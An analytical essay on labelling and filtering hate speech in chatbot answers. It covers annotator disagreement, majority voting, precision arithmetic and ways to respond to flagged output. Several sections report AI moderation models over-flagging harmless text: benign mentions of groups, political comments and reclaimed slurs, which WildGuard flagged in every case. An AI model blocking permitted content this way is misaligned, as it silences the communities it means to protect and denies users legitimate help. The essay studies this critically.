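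The researchers propose asking smaller questions about each comment. Is the attitude positive, negative or neutral? If it is negative, does it target an individual or a group, and is an individual targeted for belonging to a group? Does the comment use a derogatory term, a generalisation, an insult, sarcasm, a stereotype, a suggestion or a threat? If it makes a suggestion, does it call for violence? Based on the answers, the researchers count a negative comment as hate speech if it targets a minority and contains a suggestion or a threat.

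To test this, they gave 15 comments to 24 people. Half the people answered the yes-or-no question, with the definition from Maltese criminal law, and the other half answered the smaller questions.

| Measure | Yes-or-no question | Smaller questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw agreement | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa, as published | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Randolph's kappa, as published | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The last two rows of the table seem to be swapped. Randolph's kappa assumes that chance agreement on two labels is always 50%, so it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, which gives 0.54 and 0.69 here. Fleiss' kappa can't be higher than Randolph's when there are two labels, so it probably rose from 0.48 to 0.58, a smaller improvement than the table shows.

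Fifteen comments are too few to be conclusive. The two groups were also not quite making the same judgement, because the researchers' rule determined the final label for one group but not the other. The method is meant to work this way, but it replaces disagreement between annotators with disagreement about the rule. "For a Velan, she writes almost like an educated person" contains a stereotype but no suggestion or threat, so it would not count as hate speech under the rule. The annotators' answers would still record the stereotype, and an operator with a stricter policy could use them. Annotators agreed far less on how a comment expressed its negative attitude, which is the question most relevant to implicit hate.

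### Who notices the hostility

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were prejudiced against black people but contained no slurs or swear words. One was a question about why there was no white history month. The table gives the correlation between each attitude and participants' ratings of how racist these five posts were.

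| Annotator's attitude | Correlation with racism rating |
|---|---:|
| Endorses racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Thinks hate speech harms people | 0.53 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 |
| Holds conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Scores high on empathy | 0.29 |

The first correlation is partly due to overlap between the scale for racist beliefs and the posts. The scale measures, among other things, denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts plays down racism against black people. Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. Even so, a provider that ignores attitudes when recruiting annotators leaves an important influence on its labels to chance. Race mattered less than attitudes here. Black annotators found the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did, but their ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

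In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which contained vulgar language. Raters with racist beliefs again tended to give prejudiced posts lower ratings, but Sap and colleagues report no significant link between the ratings and raters' politics.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared how people inside and outside the target group rated statements that GPT-3 had written for ToxiGen, with three ratings per statement from each side. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the statements. Outsiders more often saw harm where group members saw none, particularly in statements about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews. For statements about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw.

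Some of that 27.5% would occur between any two sets of three people, because alpha was only 0.30 to 0.47. But the ratings also differed significantly between insiders and outsiders, so chance does not explain all of it. The direction of the difference suggests that a target group does not always want stricter moderation.

A person's group membership is a poor guide to what they will think. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that ethnicity and gender consistently helped explain polarised labels, but *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns against inferring an individual's labels from a group's average. A Velan landlord and a Velan tenant might well disagree about the weeding remark.

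What people do just before reading a text may also affect how they judge it. For *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) wrote 30 posts that resemble ordinary comments on policy or culture and contain no slurs. Some of their 104 annotators first had a short conversation with a language model about their own experience of the subject. These annotators gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others, and called 17.3% of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5%. They also agreed with each other less: alpha was 0.066, compared with 0.111 for the others. Agreement was close to chance in both groups because the researchers chose posts that they expected people with different backgrounds to read differently.

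People recruited for their direct experience of the subject did not rate harm significantly higher than other people did. Munir and colleagues conclude that background influences labels mainly when the task brings it to mind. They also treat the drop in agreement as evidence that annotators were not simply giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since that would have made them agree more. This argument is only partly convincing, because if only some annotators gave the answer they thought was wanted, ratings would rise and agreement would still fall.

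### Questions about humiliation

Few studies ask people about humiliation separately from hate. Kennedy and colleagues' survey did, but people did not use its five possible answers consistently enough. According to Sachdeva and Boudol, the scale works better for human responses when the five answers are merged into three. When nine language models answered the same question, their five answers kept the expected order.

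*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) drew on interviews with seven researchers who had experienced or studied online hate. The features used to build its questionnaire included "insult to human dignity", slander and violent tendencies.

Neither study examines whether a remark gives its target a sound reason to feel humiliated, which is Margalit's test, or compares the target's judgement with an observer's. A study of chatbot answers could ask both the target and an observer, "Would this humiliate you?" and "Would that reaction be justified?"

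### One label or several viewpoints

The usual response to disagreement is a majority vote. An output filter has to do something with each answer, and a single label gives it a clear target. Majority voting also removes careless mistakes. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, independently, the majority is right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the time. Training can improve on this. The annotators for *HateDay* practised on batches of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7, and those for *ParsHate* discussed difficult cases. A provider can publish the rule that such annotators apply, and users can hold it to that rule.

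The calculation fails when the minority knows something that the majority doesn't. Suppose one annotator in ten knows what "our friends from the river" means. The chance that at least two of three know it is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

A majority vote will therefore label the remark harmless 97% of the time, and a classifier trained on such labels will learn to label it harmless too. Adding annotators would make this worse, because most members of a large panel would almost never know the code.

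The alternative is to keep every annotator's label and train a model to predict the range of answers, or each person's answer. An operator could then see that most people find a remark acceptable but most Velans don't, and decide what to do. Kennedy and colleagues' scale takes a related approach. It adjusts for each annotator's strictness, so each annotator must be consistent, but they don't have to agree with one another.

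Modelling annotators' viewpoints has not yet solved the practical problem. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* tested training a classifier on the proportion of annotators who chose each label, and giving it a separate output for each annotator. Neither method fixed the classifier's difficulty in separating hateful posts from offensive ones. With separate outputs, accuracy fell to 24.5% on offensive posts that annotators disagreed about.

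Some of the people in Sap and colleagues' study endorse racist beliefs, and a model that represents several viewpoints will reproduce theirs too. Somebody still has to make a moral judgement about how much weight those views deserve. A majority vote has the same problem, but it is harder to see because the vote counts these people without recording who they are.

For coded terms and humiliating remarks, it is better to keep each annotator's label than to keep only the majority label, because a provider can compute the majority later but can't recover the minority's judgement from it. For texts on which trained annotators nearly always agree, a single label loses little information.

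Replacing the annotators with language models would produce more uniform labels, but not necessarily better ones. All nine models in Sachdeva and Boudol's test flagged hostility more readily than the median human. They agreed well on whether a comment called for violence (alpha 0.758), but their answers to that question did not follow the intended order from mild to severe. Compared with their overall tendency to flag hostility, they flagged it more readily when it was directed at Muslims and mostly less readily when it was directed at gay people.

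### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000,000 answers, of which 1,000 are hateful. A detector has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |

Its precision is 800 / 20,780, or about 4%. For each hateful answer it stops, it also stops 25 harmless ones. In general, if π is the share of answers that are hateful, r is recall and φ is the false-alarm rate,

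precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)φ)

Better recall would barely improve precision. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, even a detector that caught all 1,000 hateful answers would have a precision below 5%. To make half of its flags correct at 80% recall, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.08%, or about one in 1,250 harmless answers.

The average false alarm rate also doesn't show who is affected. Suppose 20,000 of the harmless answers mention Velans, and the detector wrongly flags 30% of them, or 6,000. It also wrongly flags 13,980 of the other 979,000 harmless answers, or 1.4%. The overall rate is still 2%, but a harmless answer that mentions Velans is about 21 times as likely to be flagged as one that doesn't.

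### Who bears the false alarms

*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence of this pattern in tests of three models that are now old. Llama 2 and Mixtral often flagged harmless texts that mentioned both a group and a sensitive topic, such as a news headline about vandals who had targeted the home of black women. GPT-3.5 was more balanced, so even then not all language models had this fault.

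Offensive words explain only some false alarms. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o comments that people had labelled harmless. About half of the comments it wrongly flagged contained no offensive term, though it was more likely to flag comments that did. GPT-3.5 Turbo also flagged the comment "Yes you are."

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a political setting makes false alarms more likely. They put a phrase such as "In a discussion about politics" before each of 5,000 harmless comments and compared the results with those for a neutral phrase. The political phrase raised the false-alarm rate by 0.26 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.60 for Llama 3.1. Mentioning Republicans raised it more than mentioning Democrats did. These effects are small, but even an increase of 0.26 points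 would add 2,600 false alarms per million harmless comments in political discussions.

A filter can wrongly flag posts by the people it is meant to protect. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) examined 300 posts containing three slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed as expressions of pride or friendship. At least five community members had labelled each post. Agreement between models' labels and the community's majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and it was lowest for the slur reclaimed in black communities. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed use.

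The comparison is less fair to the models than it looks. The community members had to assume that the author belonged to their group, but the basic prompt did not include this assumption. Without information about the speaker, a model can't reliably distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack. WildGuard was also designed mainly to check users' requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

A second prompt supplied that assumption along with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. It helped some models but made Llama 3 worse. ShieldGemma's prompt instead added a simpler statement that reclaimed language does not violate its policy, and the model's F1 for reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its hate scores fell for both derogatory and reclaimed posts, so it had become more lenient without getting much better at distinguishing them.

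The community members did not always agree with one another either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which introduced the posts, criticises the assumption that all members of a group experience hateful language in the same way.

In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) took sentences of implicit hate, changed only the name of the group, and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 how likely each version was to be hateful. In one example, the score was 0.88 for black people, 0.82 for immigrants and 0.69 for white people. Across *Latent Hatred*, the variance of GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores between versions of the same sentence averaged about 0.11, or a standard deviation of roughly 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

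When the scores varied too much, a second prompt asked the model to judge the sentence without regard to the group. The variance then fell to about 0.00007, but the prompt had also told the model to keep all the scores within 0.02 of each other and to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to them in turn. Those three offsets alone have a variance of 0.000067, so the drop shows that the model followed the instruction to give equal scores, but not that the scores were right.

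Equal scores across groups are not always right, either. The remark about locking the door would be puzzling but harmless if it named a group that nobody suspects of theft. All the test sentences were hateful in their original form, so the experiment did not measure false alarms directly, but it does show how the same threshold can treat groups differently.

### How far to go

Assimakopoulos and colleagues discuss a comment that Malta "simply has not got the room to keep receiving these people". They interpret "these people" as separating residents who belong from newcomers who don't, and they place the comment near the mild end of their continuum. A critic could reply that an island's size is relevant to its immigration policy, and that opponents of immigration need some way to refer to immigrants.

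One argument for flagging such remarks is that repeating them can reinforce racist attitudes. Assimakopoulos and colleagues cite Fortuna and Nunes, who hold for this reason that even jokes should count as hate speech when they discriminate. The argument has some force for chatbots, since one model can give the same demeaning answer to thousands of people. Supporters can also argue that under a rule limited to open hostility, people could avoid being flagged by phrasing their hostility politely, and that people can easily call anything "satire".

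People who fear suppression doubt that moderators can reliably tell hateful speech from legitimate speech. Annotators rejected 36% of SoftHateBench's veiled posts, although the researchers had written them to be hateful. A filter strict enough to catch the rest may also catch a speech for lower immigration, a sketch that mocks a bigoted mayor by giving him bigoted lines, and a Velan's complaint about being called vermin. Laws also differ, and *xList-Hate* notes that a country's commitment to free expression affects what it punishes as hate speech and sometimes what it counts as hate speech.

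Part of the disagreement disappears if the chatbot's own speech is separated from text it helps a user write. An operator can hold the chatbot's own speech to a stricter standard, because a filter silences nobody when it stops the chatbot from volunteering that Velans make wonderful drivers, but it obstructs a person with something to say when it blocks help with a speech or a sketch. The two sides still disagree when a user asks for a polite argument that Velans raise crime. They dispute how much harm such an argument does and whether the operator or the reader should judge it.

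### Responses between passing and blocking

A flag doesn't have to lead to a block. Let p be the probability that a flagged answer is hateful, H the harm of letting a hateful answer through, and C the cost of acting on a harmless one. If acting removes the harm, it is worthwhile when

H / C > (1 − p) / p

At the precision calculated above, the right-hand side is 25, so blocking makes sense only if one missed hateful answer does at least 25 times as much harm as one wrongly blocked answer. That may be true of a call for violence, but it is hard to believe of an ambiguous remark about weeds. If a milder action does a fifth as much harm as blocking when it is wrong, the missed answer needs to do only 5 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one.

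Human review is one such response. Chance and Chang recommend automating decisions only where the meaning doesn't depend on who is speaking, and leaving the rest to people. At 30 seconds each, the 20,780 flagged answers would take 173 hours to read, and review is too slow for live chat. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the hateful answers and cleared 95% of the harmless ones, they would still block more harmless answers (999) than hateful ones (720).

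Sending reviewers only the cases about which the detector is unsure might save time, but only if the detector's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that the best measure of GPT-3.5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones well on ToxiGen (area under the curve 0.959) but poorly on the harder *Latent Hatred* (0.667), where reviewers would most need a reliable measure. Newer models may do better, but an operator should check their confidence measures on implicit hate before relying on them.

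Rewriting suits answers in which the chatbot gives its own advice. It could compare the candidate's experience with the requirements of the finance job instead of praising Velans as drivers. If the flag was a false alarm, the manager still gets a useful answer. But when the exact words matter, rewriting can do damage that no one notices. For example, if a Velan asks for help with a complaint, the word "vermin" needs to stay in it.

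Adding context leaves the answer intact. The subtitle of *Explain the Flag* describes the aim as "contextualizing hate speech beyond censorship", and an operator could do this with the argument about Velans and crime by adding the actual figures and pointing out that they don't justify expelling anyone. Context works best when the answer makes a claim that evidence can address. A note explaining "our friends from the river" would warn readers who didn't know the code, but it would also teach it to them. If the answer was harmless and really about people who live by a river, the note would introduce an insult that wasn't there.
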